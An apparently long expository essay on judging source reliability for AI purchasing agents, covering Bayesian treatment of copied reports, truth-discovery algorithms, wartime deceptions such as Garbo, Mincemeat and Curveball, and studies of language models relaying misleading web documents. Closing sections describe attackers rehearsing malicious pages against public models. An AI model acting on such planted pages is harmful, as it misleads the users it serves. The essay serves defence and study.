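With an even chance of copying, the agent averages the two cases. If the refund is real, the second review agrees with a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it isn't, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.6, which raises the probability that the refund is real from 0.30 to 0.41. This is well below the midpoint between 0.30 and 0.77, because seeing the reviews agree also raises the chance that one writer copied the other, from 50% to about 76%.

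Copied errors are common on the web. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives examples of rumours that spread across many sites, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false story about a second bankruptcy of United Airlines. An agent that judged a story by the number of sites reporting it would have become more confident in each of these as it spread.

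### Two strangers and a seven-digit number

Agreement between independent sources can be strong evidence even when each source is nearly worthless alone. In Tucker's example, an analyst wants a seven-digit code. A source who can't remember it gives seven digits anyway, warning that they could be anything. The analyst learns nothing. Then a second source, with no connection to the first and no more confidence, gives the same seven digits. Two random guesses would match only once in ten million times, so the analyst can be nearly certain that something other than chance produced the match.

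Agreement between sources proves more when there were more possible answers. For a seven-digit number, a third matching source adds almost nothing. For a yes-or-no question, two guessers agree half the time, so the analyst needs many more sources. Tucker says that seven sources bring the chance of accidental agreement below 1%, but the method Tucker used for the seven-digit number gives eight, because the first source can give either answer and only the other seven have to match it. An agent should look for agreement on specifics. Two unconnected workshops that both measure a pump's flow at 187 litres a minute are much stronger evidence than five reviews that call the pump "good".

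Reports that don't match by chance may still match for a reason unrelated to the truth. Both strangers might have remembered the number of a well-known taxi firm. Tucker therefore splits the work into three stages. The analyst asks first whether the matching reports have any common origin or arose separately, then how the information got from that origin to each source, and finally what the origin was. If two well-placed agents who don't know of each other both report a purchase of aluminium tubes, the purchase almost certainly happened. Their agreement doesn't show whether the tubes were for rockets or for nuclear centrifuges.

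Sources who share a motive can agree without ever having communicated. The losing side in a civil war wants foreign help, so its members will tell any foreign power that the enemy is weak and that victory is certain. Their agreement is evidence only of what they want. Agreement is better evidence that a claim is true when the sources are speaking against their own interests.

Tracing the route means following each report back to see whether the paths cross. Tucker counts sources as independent if no information passed between them, even if one influenced the other. For example, if investigators tell one witness that another has talked, without saying what about, and the witness then talks too, the two accounts are still independent. Differences in style, vocabulary and technical knowledge suggest separate origins, and so does hostility between the sources. Evidence that they met or communicated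 suggests a shared origin. Tucker thinks that if the services had traced their reports on Iraq's weapons programme, they would probably have found that the paths met in political organisations in the West, not at any event in Iraq.

A purchasing agent can do some of this with little effort by checking which review appeared first, whether the two share odd phrases or the same photograph, and whether both link to the manufacturer's brochure. One person posting under two names may leave no such traces, since people who set out to deceive try to avoid leaving them.

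### Why detail from one source should not persuade

Tucker argues that a long, vivid account from a single source should seem less likely to be true than a bare statement, even though it feels truer. Suppose the review says that the refund came on the third day, by transfer from a bank in Leeds, with a handwritten note. Every detail is one more thing that has to be true, so the prior for the whole story must be lower than the 5% for "the refund arrived". If it is 0.5% and the likelihood ratio is still 8, the probability of the story is about 0.04, against 0.30 for the bare claim.

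Keeping the ratio at 8 is a strong assumption, however. A newspaper that prints a winning seven-digit lottery number is reporting something with a prior of one in ten million, and readers rightly believe it. A misprint could have produced any of millions of other numbers, so the probability of this particular report, if it is false, is also tiny. Similarly, a liar who makes up a bank could have put it in any town. The detailed story is never more probable than the bare claim it contains, but the detail can change the probability of the bare claim, depending on who tends to supply it. If honest and fake customers mention banks and notes equally often, the probability of the refund stays at 0.30. If fake customers mention them more often, because it makes their stories more convincing, the agent should lower its estimate below 0.30.

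Tucker suggests that detail persuades people because they often see detailed stories turn out to be true when several witnesses have told them separately, and they forget that the stories were credible because the witnesses agreed. Scammers exploit that habit with letters about a fallen dictator's bank deposits. Detail becomes valuable when a second independent source gives the same details, as with the seven digits. It also gives the agent something to check, such as whether the bank exists.

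### Estimating accuracy and copying together

The methods so far need someone to supply each source's accuracy and the chance that one source copied another. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) estimates both from the sources' answers alone. It addresses truth discovery, the problem of picking the right value for each of many facts when sites disagree and nobody has recorded who copied whom. Its example is five sites that list where five computer scientists work.

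| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

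Site 1 is right about everyone. Sites 4 and 5 copied from Site 3, and Site 5 made an error in copying. Because of the copying, a majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong.

When two sites give the same answer, a false answer is stronger evidence of copying than a true one. A fact has one true value, so accurate sites will agree on it without any contact, but it has many false values, so two sites seldom give the same one by accident. Let ε be the chance that a site working alone gets a fact wrong, n the number of possible wrong values, and c the share of a copier's values that it copies. Bayes' rule gives the odds that one site copied from the other. The right-hand column uses the settings ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, which Dong and colleagues chose for their test on real data.

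| For each fact on which the two sites | Multiply the odds of copying by | Value |
|---|---|---|
| give the same true value | (1 − ε + cε) ÷ (1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| give the same false value | (cn + ε − cε) ÷ ε | about 400 |
| give different values | 1 − c | 0.2 |

One shared mistake therefore outweighs dozens of shared truths. The catch is that the program must know which values are true before it can detect copying, and must know about copying before it can tell which values are true. The full algorithm goes round in a loop:

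1. Give every site the same accuracy, for example 0.8.
2. For each pair of sites, work out the probability that one copied from the other. If the values they share are much more or less accurate than one site's values overall, that site is probably the copier.
3. Give each site a voting weight of ln(nA ÷ (1 − A)), where A is its accuracy. This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. With n = 100, a site that is right 90% of the time gives the true value with probability 0.9 and any particular false one with probability 0.001, a ratio of 900.
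4. Count the sites one at a time, likely originals first, and shrink each site's vote according to the chance that it copied from a site already counted. If three sites agree, each pair has a 40% chance of copying and c is 0.8, they count as 1 + 0.68 + 0.46 = 2.14 sites instead of three.
5. Add up the votes for each value and convert the totals to probabilities.
6. Set each site's accuracy to the average probability of its values, and return to step 2 until the accuracies stop changing.

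After one round on the example, the three sites with the shared errors still look slightly better than Site 1. By the fourth round, the program gets all five scientists right. It stops after the eleventh round with estimated accuracies of 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21 for the five sites, compared with true shares of 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Dong and colleagues also ran the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops to work out who wrote 1,263 books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers. Majority voting got 71% of the author lists right. Accounting for the bookshops' accuracy alone raised this to 79%, for copying between them alone to 83%, and for both to 87%. Treating similar spellings as partial agreement added another two percentage points. Voting among only the ten most-copied bookshops got 58% right, so wide copying was not a sign of accuracy.

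Tucker calls it a fallacy to infer a source's reliability from its agreement with others, since an adversary can set up many sources that back one another. These experiments partly support that view. In simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, a program that learned accuracy from agreement and ignored copying did worse than a plain vote, because the copiers made one another look accurate. A version that also checked for copying did better than the vote. A program can therefore learn something about reliability from agreement, but only if it checks for copying from the first round.

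The method has limits that matter to an agent. The figure of 400 assumes that all wrong values are equally likely, but some mistakes are more common than others. For example, two sites may both list a scientist's old employer because neither has updated its page. Dong and colleagues offer extensions for such cases. They also tested the method on 25 ordinary sources plus a group colluding to plant a false value. A thousand colluding sources that copied everything from one another couldn't change the method's conclusion about a single fact, but six could when each copied only half of its values and filled in the rest at random.

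*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, a paper from November 2026, identifies a deeper problem.

The paper shows that judging copying by the current estimate of the truth is circular when the copiers are in the majority. The program treats their shared error as true, and sharing a true answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, so the program misses the copying. The paper's own method instead uses provenance, or how often sources give the same answers, right or wrong.

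An agent buying pumps also has too little data for this method. Dong and colleagues found 508 probable cases of copying among the 2,916 pairs of bookshops that shared at least ten books. A manufacturer, a magazine, a forum and a dealer may share only three or four facts about one pump. The method would suit a company that kept every claim its agents had read across thousands of purchases better than an agent working on a single order.

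### Ranks in place of probabilities

Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, combines the letter and the number without probabilities, partly because people disagree about what the words mean as percentages. In one study Icard cites, officers' figures for "possible" ranged from 4% to 80%. Samet also found that army captains gave the number much more weight than the letter, so Icard's logic starts with the credibility number and adjusts it up or down according to the source's letter.

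An A source improves the number by three steps, a B source by two and a C source by one. An F source leaves it alone. A D source worsens it by one step and an E source by two, and the result always stays between 1 and 5. If the number is 6, so that the officer has nothing to compare the report with, the letter alone decides, from 1 for an A source to 5 for an E source, and F6 stays at 6. The rules give these results:

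| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **D** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **E** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **F** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

In Icard's example, a source says that their country is building eight nuclear submarines. If the officer knows that the country has received eight hulls but has not decided to buy reactors, the report starts at 2, "probably true". The source is graded D, which lowers the report to 3, "possibly true".

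The scheme is quick, needs no estimates beyond the grades and can still represent ignorance. But the steps don't do what Icard wanted. Changing the letter from A to E can move the result by four steps, the full range of the 1 to 5 scale, so the letter can outweigh the number. An A5 report scores 2 and an E1 report scores 3, which ranks A5 as more likely to be true, whereas Samet's captains thought E1 was far more likely. The manufacturer's doubtful claim about its seals, a B4, would become "probably true". Icard concedes that the size of the steps may seem somewhat arbitrary.

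In the logic, a report from an E source always counts against the claim, but under Bayes' rule it does so only if the source is more likely to make the report when the claim is false than when it is true. A source that says the same thing whatever the facts has a ratio of 1, and the agent should ignore it. The logic's rules also don't distinguish a second source from a copy of the first. Two B sources in succession would raise a 5 to a 3 and then to a 1, even if one had copied the other's text. The ranks may be good enough for sorting single reports, but an agent needs probabilities to combine reports or to decide whether to spend money.

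### How probable is probable enough

Suppose that acting on a claim brings a gain if the claim is true and a loss if it is false, and that doing nothing brings neither. Acting is worthwhile on average when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss, which rearranges to:

act when p > loss ÷ (loss + gain)

Suppose an unknown dealer offers the forty pumps for £100 less than the manufacturer but wants a £5,000 deposit, which the company loses if the dealer is a fraud. The agent should pay only if the probability that the dealer is honest exceeds 5,000 ÷ 5,100, or 0.98. If half of such dealers are honest, one good review with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the probability to 0.89, which is too low. A second, independent review with the same ratio raises it to 0.985, which is just enough. If the second review is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 0.89 and the agent should not pay.

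The threshold depends on the action rather than the claim. At 0.89, the agent can reasonably shortlist the dealer for a person to review, since a wrong entry wastes a few minutes. A payment method that limits the possible loss to £200 would lower the threshold for buying to 0.67.

A large promised gain also lowers the threshold. If the discount dealer offers to return £4,500 of a £5,000 payment, the threshold falls to 0.53. Two independent reviews would give a probability of 0.77, which is above the threshold, but two that may be copies would give only 0.41. A fraudster could bring the threshold as low as they liked by promising more, so the agent has to lower its prior as the promise grows.

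The formula also assumes that the agent must either pay or walk away, but it can often find out more first. With the £100 saving and a probability of 0.89, paying at once would lose the company about £470 on average. A phone call that established whether the dealer was honest would be worth up to £89, because the agent could then pay only honest dealers.

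## How deceivers and fabricators got past source grading

The calculations for the pump dealer allowed for one reviewer copying another, but not for a fraudster who writes every review after working out what the reader will check. Intelligence services have long dealt with people like that. During the Second World War, Britain misled Germany with spies, radio traffic and a corpse. About sixty years later, an Iraqi refugee misled the United States about biological weapons, apparently on his own initiative. Most of the professionals they fooled did check something.

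### The Double-Cross System and Garbo

MI5, the British security service, caught German spies in Britain and had many of them keep reporting to Germany under its control. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, claims that MI5 "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country" for most of the war. Masterman wrote the book in 1945 as an official report. He had served on the Twenty Committee, which met every week from January 1941 to May 1945 to decide what the agents could tell the Germans. Much of what the committee approved was true, because the Germans would only believe a lie from someone who had told them the truth for months or years.

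The best of these agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, British officials turned him away three times in 1941. He then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid to send him to England as a spy, but went to Lisbon instead and made up his reports from a guidebook, reference works and magazines. In one he described men in Glasgow who would do anything for a litre of wine, and the Germans didn't notice the mistake. The British brought him to London in April 1942, where he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network of 27 sub-agents, each with a life story.

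A letter to the Germans reported that one of the imaginary men, on the Clyde, had seen a convoy leave in Mediterranean camouflage in November 1942. The ships were real and were going to the Allied landings in North Africa. MI5 had the letter postmarked well before the landings but timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but his last reports had been "magnificent".

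Masterman says the Germans often passed agents' reports on without grading them. But a conscientious officer using the Admiralty Code would probably have given Garbo an A or a B, since his checkable reports kept proving true. Tucker warns in *From Unreliable Sources* that an adversary can exploit such a record by sending many true reports of little value and then one damaging falsehood. A possible remedy is to count only a source's reports on matters of similar importance. In Garbo's case that would have left the Germans with almost nothing, because he had never before told them where the Allies would invade France.

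The sub-agents would also have helped Garbo get a good credibility number. Some wrote to the Germans directly, in their own style and to their own cover addresses, so a German officer could compare Garbo's account with his deputy's without realizing that both letters came from the same office.

The people best placed to catch the deception also had reasons not to. Any officer of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, could recruit and run agents, and his prestige and presumably his income depended on how good they seemed. When someone in Berlin doubted an agent, that agent's own spymaster led the defence. MI5 once had an agent make blatant blunders so that the Germans would realise he was under British control and think better of their other agents by comparison, but the Germans went on trusting him. They usually kept trusting agents who warned of invasions of Norway that never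 came, too, since they could suppose that the Allies had changed their plans or had fooled an honest spy.

MI5 cites the official history's view that Garbo's network gave the Germans in Spain so much material that they stopped trying to get new spies into Britain. They therefore had no independent agents who might have contradicted him.

Masterman was judging his own side's work, but he attributed its success to luck as well as skill, and he did not expect such luck again. The fall of France had cut Britain off from the Continent, and the British could read enough secret German traffic to see which reports Berlin believed.

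### Fortitude

In 1944 the British used this accumulated trust for Operation Fortitude, the deception that protected the Normandy landings. By spring the Germans could tell that the invasion would come somewhere between Cherbourg and Dunkirk. The British wanted them to expect it late and at the eastern end, around Calais, and to keep expecting a landing there after the real one. Hitler already thought Calais was the most likely place, so the British mostly had to keep him from changing his mind.

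They did this by inventing much of an army group and placing it in south-east England. Masterman explains that German staff officers put little trust in a minister's indiscretions. They wanted to know which division was where and draw their own conclusions, so the agents sent them small facts. One, supposedly a farm worker with a friend in Kent, sent railway timetables for moving troops to the ports. Another, who spent weekends in Bristol, said she had seen hardly any troop movements in the south-west. Radio operators produced the signals that the missing divisions would have sent, and dummy landing craft gave the Germans something to see. The Germans could check these channels against one another, but the same deception staff had planned them all.

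They also had one check that the British didn't control, the prisoners they took in France, but it made matters worse. The agents had reported real divisions as well as invented ones, and when the real ones turned up in Normandy, prisoners confirmed what the agents had said about them. The Germans concluded that the rest of the reports were equally sound. But the invented divisions had supposedly not crossed the Channel, so the Germans had no reason to expect prisoners from them, and the check could only test reports that were true.

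On 9 June, three days after the landings, Garbo sent a long message for the German High Command. He said that the Allies had had 75 divisions in Britain on the day of the invasion (the real figure was about 50), and that none of those in the south-east had yet moved, so Normandy must be a diversion. Two days later Berlin described his network's recent reports as confirmed without exception. MI5 says that Germany kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions around Calais throughout July and August. Masterman gives a smaller figure of about seven divisions kept out of the fighting for a fortnight. He declines to say how much of this was due to the agents and how much to the fake radio signals or dummy equipment, and their effects would be hard to separate.

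The attack on Calais never came, but Garbo's standing with the Germans rose. They apparently decided that the Allies had meant to land there and had dropped the plan because Normandy went so well. On 29 July they told him he had won the Iron Cross.

### Mincemeat

A year earlier the British had run a deception without an agent. On 30 April 1943 a submarine released a corpse in battledress off Huelva, in southern Spain, with a briefcase of letters between senior commanders. The letters implied that the Allies would land in Greece and, through a joke about sardines, in Sardinia. They also said that the Allies would pretend to be preparing to invade Sicily, which was the real target. The idea came from an earlier aircraft crash, after which papers from a body on a Spanish beach had reached the Germans.

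Spanish officials got the letters out without breaking the seals, let the Germans copy them and put them back. Meanwhile, the British naval attaché in Madrid asked for the briefcase with growing urgency, as if it held real secrets.

In Berlin the letters went to Alexis von Roenne, whom the CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies* calls the able head of the army intelligence office that dealt with western Europe. An extract from Ben Macintyre's book on the operation, in Far Outliers' *Nazi Intelligence Failure in 1943?* (2026), quotes his assessment of 11 May that the circumstances of the discovery, with the form and contents of the letters, were "absolutely convincing proof" of their reliability. His office normally wanted corroboration before it believed anything from the Abwehr, but this time he had only the Madrid station's second-hand account of the discovery. No German had examined the body,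 and the Germans had held the original letters for only an hour, too short a time for forensic tests.

The men who had signed these letters had perfect access to the plans, and they seemed to have no motive to mislead, since they were writing to each other. The remaining question was whether the briefcase had really been lost. Most of the evidence for that came from the dead man's pockets, including the stubs of two London theatre tickets for 22 April, which implied that he had travelled by air. The stubs agreed with the letters because the same people had packed both. In Bayesian terms, the stubs' likelihood ratio was close to 1, since a careful forger was at least as likely to supply them as a real officer was to keep them.

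Masterman, drawing on captured documents, says the Germans raised the question of a plot but didn't pursue it. They sent troops to Greece and reinforced Sardinia at least as fast as Sicily. Later they came to expect an attack on Sicily as well, so the deception didn't fool them completely.

Macintyre also raises the possibility that von Roenne, who loathed Hitler, endorsed the letters knowing they were false. If so, the check failed because he deliberately let the letters through.

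### Curveball

Curveball seems to have acted on his own initiative. The National Security Archive, citing CBS News, says he appeared in a German refugee centre in 1999 and brought himself to the attention of German intelligence. He said he was a chemical engineer who had worked on mobile laboratories that made biological weapons for Iraq. The Germans questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent almost 100 reports to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let the Americans question him.

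The branch that distributed the reports saw its job as passing them on, and left the analysts to decide whether to believe them. The analysts could judge only the information. It was detailed and technically sound, American contractors showed that the design would work, and photographs confirmed that some of the buildings existed. In October 2002 the agencies' joint estimate of Iraq's weapons described Curveball as "credible". This apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought the agencies were vouching for the man. To prevent this confusion, the Admiralty Code uses a letter to grade the source's reliability and a separate number to grade the information's credibility. The estimate used one word for both, although nobody had established how reliable Curveball was.

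The estimate also cited multiple sources for the mobile laboratories. Besides Curveball, who supplied about a hundred reports, there were three other sources with one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator. But it had not withdrawn his report or attached the notice to it, and within months analysts were using it again. Another of the three took back his story after the invasion. Several allied intelligence services had also judged Curveball's core account reliable, but this was not broad support, because they were all judging the same man's account.

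One allied service warned the CIA in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it still thought much of what he said was true. At a heated CIA meeting that December, an operations officer argued that nobody had vetted him, and that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described. A weapons analyst replied that the source's information was detailed, accurate and corroborated, and won the argument. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the United Nations.

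After the invasion, investigators found no such laboratories. Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the programme began, and was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have seen a fatal accident there. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and then withdrew all his reports. It thought he had lied to get asylum.

The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that a US commission, which examined the affair in 2005, thought having no human sources was better than "being seduced by a human source who is telling lies". The commission also found that Curveball had influenced judgements on subjects about which he claimed no inside knowledge. Some analysts became surer that Iraq was hiding chemical weapons because they believed, on his word, that it was hiding biological ones.

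### What one controller does to the arithmetic

In all four cases, the readers gave weight to items that would have looked the same whether the story was true or false. Bayes' rule can set an upper limit on how strongly such items support the story.

Let d be the chance that one adversary controls all the sources and would send the report whether or not it is true. Otherwise the sources are honest and independent. For the customer reviews in the pump example, an honest source reports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 8. With a single source and the possibility of control, the ratio becomes:

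(d + (1 − d) × 0.8) ÷ (d + (1 − d) × 0.1)

If d is 0.1, this is 0.82 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.3, so a one-in-ten chance of control removes nearly half the report's value.

For more sources, the agent replaces 0.8 and 0.1 with the probabilities that all the honest sources would report the claim, which are 0.8 × 0.8 and 0.1 × 0.1 for two sources, and so on. The top of the fraction is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The bottom can't fall below d, because the adversary sends the reports even when the claim is false. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1/d, however many sources agree. The last column of the table applies this to an unknown dealer with an even chance of being honest.

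| Sources, all agreeing | Ratio if they are certainly honest | Ratio if d = 0.1 | Probability that the dealer is honest, if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.3 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 64 | 6.2 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 512 | 5.6 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 3.9 | 0.80 |
| 10 | about 1 billion | 2.0 | 0.66 |

The ratio falls after the second source because honest sources sometimes miss true claims. Ten honest reviewers would all report a true claim only about 11% of the time, so complete agreement among ten starts to suggest that one author wrote all the reviews. This assumes that the agent knows how many sources had the chance to report. If honest sources never missed a true claim, the ratio would rise and level off near 10.

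In the earlier calculation, the agent needed a probability of 0.98 to pay a £5,000 deposit, and two independent reviews were just enough. With d at 0.1, no number of reviews can raise the probability above 10/11, or 0.91, so the agent should not pay on reviews alone. It needs evidence from outside the group that the fraudster may control. Suppose two reviews have brought the odds to 6.2 to 1, and a customer already known to the company then vouches for the dealer. If that reference also has a ratio of 8, the odds rise to almost 50 to 1, which is about what the deposit requires.

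Honest dealers have less need to write their own reviews, so the chance of control may depend on whether the claim is true. In that case the limit comes from the chance of control when the claim is false, which may be well above 0.1 for a web page with something to sell.

A record of accurate reports doesn't necessarily lower d. MI5's imaginary spy on the Clyde reported the convoy, as a loyal German spy there would have. If both are equally likely to send accurate reports of that kind, even a hundred such reports don't change d. Only a report that a controlled agent would be reluctant to send can lower it, such as a warning of the North African landings in time to sink the ships. The Twenty Committee existed largely to prevent its agents from sending reports like that.

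Nobody can measure d, and the 0.1 here is only an illustration. But leaving d out is the same as setting it to zero, which removes the limit on the combined ratio. Von Roenne did this in writing when he called the letters' reliability proved. The formula also applies to a lone fabricator. If there was a one-in-ten chance that Curveball would tell his story regardless of the facts, the combined ratio of his hundred reports could never have exceeded 10.

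### Checking for deception

Randolph Pherson and Richards Heuer, who wrote a handbook of techniques for intelligence analysts, recommend four checklists with a total of 18 questions. Western University's *AI and Disinformation*, an article by the teacher of a course on espionage, summarises them. The right-hand column below applies the checklists to the cases above.

| Checklist | What it asks | What it might have caught |
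|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means (MOM) | Who would gain from deceiving the reader, and could they do it? | Curveball wanted asylum, and became less helpful once he had permission to stay |
| Past opposition practices (POP) | Has this opponent done it before, and do present circumstances favour it? | The Allies had hidden the target of one invasion behind false plans a year before Normandy |
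| Manipulability of sources (MOSES) | How reliable are the sources, and could someone be feeding them? | The Germans knew Garbo's sub-agents only through letters and radio messages |
| Evaluation of evidence (EVE) | Does other evidence agree, and did it come from somewhere else? | The theatre stubs and the letters came from the same corpse |

The article tries the checklists on a chatbot. Its author had written an anecdote about a scientist who keeps failing to work out a magician's trick, and asked Google's Gemini whether it was true. Gemini identified the men as the physicist Richard Feynman and the magician James Randi, attributed the story to a friend of Feynman's, and added that it suited both men's characters. The last point is weak because the story would suit many scientists and magicians. The friend's account exists, but Feynman works out the tricks in it, and only reading it revealed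 the discrepancy.

One worked example doesn't show that the checklists make analysts more accurate. They are also weak in wartime, or on a page that sells something, because the answer to the first question is always yes. Their value is probably in helping the reader decide where to look next. If an answer under manipulability is worrying, an agent should look for a source that the suspect could not have reached.

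The checklists rest on the premise that deception works best when it plays to the victim's biases, which reflects Heuer's work on the psychology of analysis. People accept what they want to hear or what fits their worldview and past experience. The more they depend on a source, the more readily they reject criticism of it and recall its information. An Allied landing at Calais fit Hitler's expectations. American agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to do so again. By late 2002, abandoning Curveball as a source would have meant abandoning most of the biological weapons estimate.

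### True evidence taken for deception

Suspicion can cause errors too. In the Curveball affair, analysts were on guard against deception by the Iraqi government, and this led them to dismiss evidence against Curveball, the source who was deceiving them. Satellite photographs of the site where he said the mobile laboratories came and went showed a wall across their route. The photographs were accurate, but Iraq had a long record of hiding its weapons from inspectors, and analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure that the Iraqis had put up to mislead anyone studying satellite images. They also took the inspectors' years of fruitless searching as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden.

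Once a reader allows that any contrary evidence may have been planted, no evidence can count against what they already believe. An analyst can guard against this by writing down beforehand what would lower a source's grade. If the analysts had agreed in 2001 that a solid obstacle on the laboratories' route would count against Curveball, they would have found it harder to explain the wall away.

A deceiver can also exploit suspicion. The Mincemeat letters named Sicily as a fake target so that the Germans would dismiss any real preparations they noticed as part of the deception. Similarly, a fraudster might post clumsy fake praise for an honest competitor, expecting a web agent to spot the fakes and grade the competitor lower.

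A victim who sees through a carefully chosen lie can use it to infer the truth. Zabecki (2023), in *Operation Mincemeat*, notes that if the Germans had seen through the letters, they might have taken them as proof that the Allies were going to Sicily. The planners of Fortitude worried enough about this risk to consider silencing every agent outside Garbo's network. But inferring the opposite of what a report says works only if the reader is sure who is lying, and a reader who does this with an honest report ends up worse off than one who ignores it.

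General distrust also has drawbacks. If the purchasing agent set d at 0.5 for every unfamiliar dealer, the limit on the ratio would be 2. A dealer with an even chance of being honest could then never get above 0.67, however many satisfied customers it had. The agent would be safe from fake reviews, but the company would keep buying from the same few suppliers. MI5 was also too cautious, restricting what its agents said for years in case independent German spies were checking on them. There were no such spies, and Masterman regretted the missed opportunities.

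### What an agent could do, and where the comparison fails

Drawing on these cases, a purchasing agent could keep separate records for claims with different stakes, so that a supplier's hundreds of accurate flow rates don't make it more trusted when it announces a new bank account. It could also record each claim's origin and the route it took, and pass on that list instead of a phrase like "several sources confirm". This matters most when one agent summarises pages for another, since that is how a single refugee came to be counted as multiple sources. With the same list, the agent could withdraw anything that had depended on a fabricator, which the Defense Intelligence Agency failed to do. Before any large payment, the agent could look for one piece of evidence that the seller didn't supply and couldn't have arranged.

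An AI agent may drop a source it has relied on more readily than an Abwehr spymaster did, because it has no career to protect. In other respects it is worse off than the German analysts were. To build a source's record, Britain's Twenty Committee had to give away true information about a country at war, whereas a fraudster can copy accurate pump specifications from the manufacturer's site without giving anything up.

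The bigger difference is that the fraudster can rehearse. The British had to work out whether Berlin still believed an agent from the Germans' questions and payments, remarks at meetings and intercepted messages. Each attempt took weeks or months, and a bad mistake might have exposed the whole system. Someone attacking an agent built on a public language model can test a draft page on that model, change the wording and try again. Zscaler's researchers tested one malicious page on 26 models in a sandbox, and the people who made the page could have done the same. If each new version had a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. A successful version might then work on many other agents that use the same model, whereas the Mincemeat letters had to convince one particular office in Berlin once.

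An attacker can rehearse only against what they can copy. A fraudster can find out what kind of page the model rates as trustworthy, but not which suppliers the company has used before or what telephone number the manufacturer gave on last year's invoice. Checks that rely on such private records should be harder to fool than the model's general impression of a page.

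## How language models weigh sources

An agent with no private records to check and no separate grading system can judge a page only by the model's general impression of it. Researchers have tested how reliable that impression is by showing models misleading pages and counting how often the models acted on them.

### Sixty misleading documents

Schlichtkrull gave 19 language models the role of a research assistant. Each model saw a user's task and one misleading document, presented as a search result, and had to answer yes or no when asked whether to pass the document on to the user. One document advertised monthly returns of 8–12% from a cryptocurrency fund. There were 60 scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted them, and Schlichtkrull edited them for plausibility.

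Claude Sonnet 4 did best, but it still relayed 37 of the 60 documents (61.7%). Three models relayed 59. Schlichtkrull reports an average of 88.6%, although the 19 listed rates average 87.7%. The models did worst on fake charities, where only one model stopped any, and it stopped one out of ten.

Schlichtkrull then repeated the test with extra text in the prompt: a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The table shows how often the models still passed the document on.

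| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of all 19 | 87.7% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 4.7% |

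The source warning worked better than the refutation for every model. Samet's army captains, by contrast, gave more weight to the credibility number than to the source's letter grade. The comparison is loose because nobody matched the warnings and refutations for strength.

These results show that models can use information about a source when they have it. They are much weaker evidence of how well an agent would do in practice, because Schlichtkrull wrote the warnings knowing that every document was misleading, and the prompt introduced the warnings with the word "However". A real agent would have to find or produce its own warnings, and some would be wrong. Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated fact-checking systems get only 60–65% of real claims right.

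The test also included no honest documents, so it couldn't measure how often a model wrongly rejects one. A model that always answered no would have scored perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B may have read the refutations carefully, or it may refuse anything that comes with a criticism, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. The high failure rates without help are also partly a result of the design, because the models couldn't search and a well-made page for a fake charity looks like a page for a real one.

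In a side experiment, Schlichtkrull gave Grok 3 its developer's official instructions, which include the advice "do not blindly trust sources". The failure rate fell from 91.7% to 65%. But it was 70% when Schlichtkrull deleted the lines of advice and kept the rest, so the advice accounted for only three fewer failures across the 60 documents.

### Ratings of news outlets

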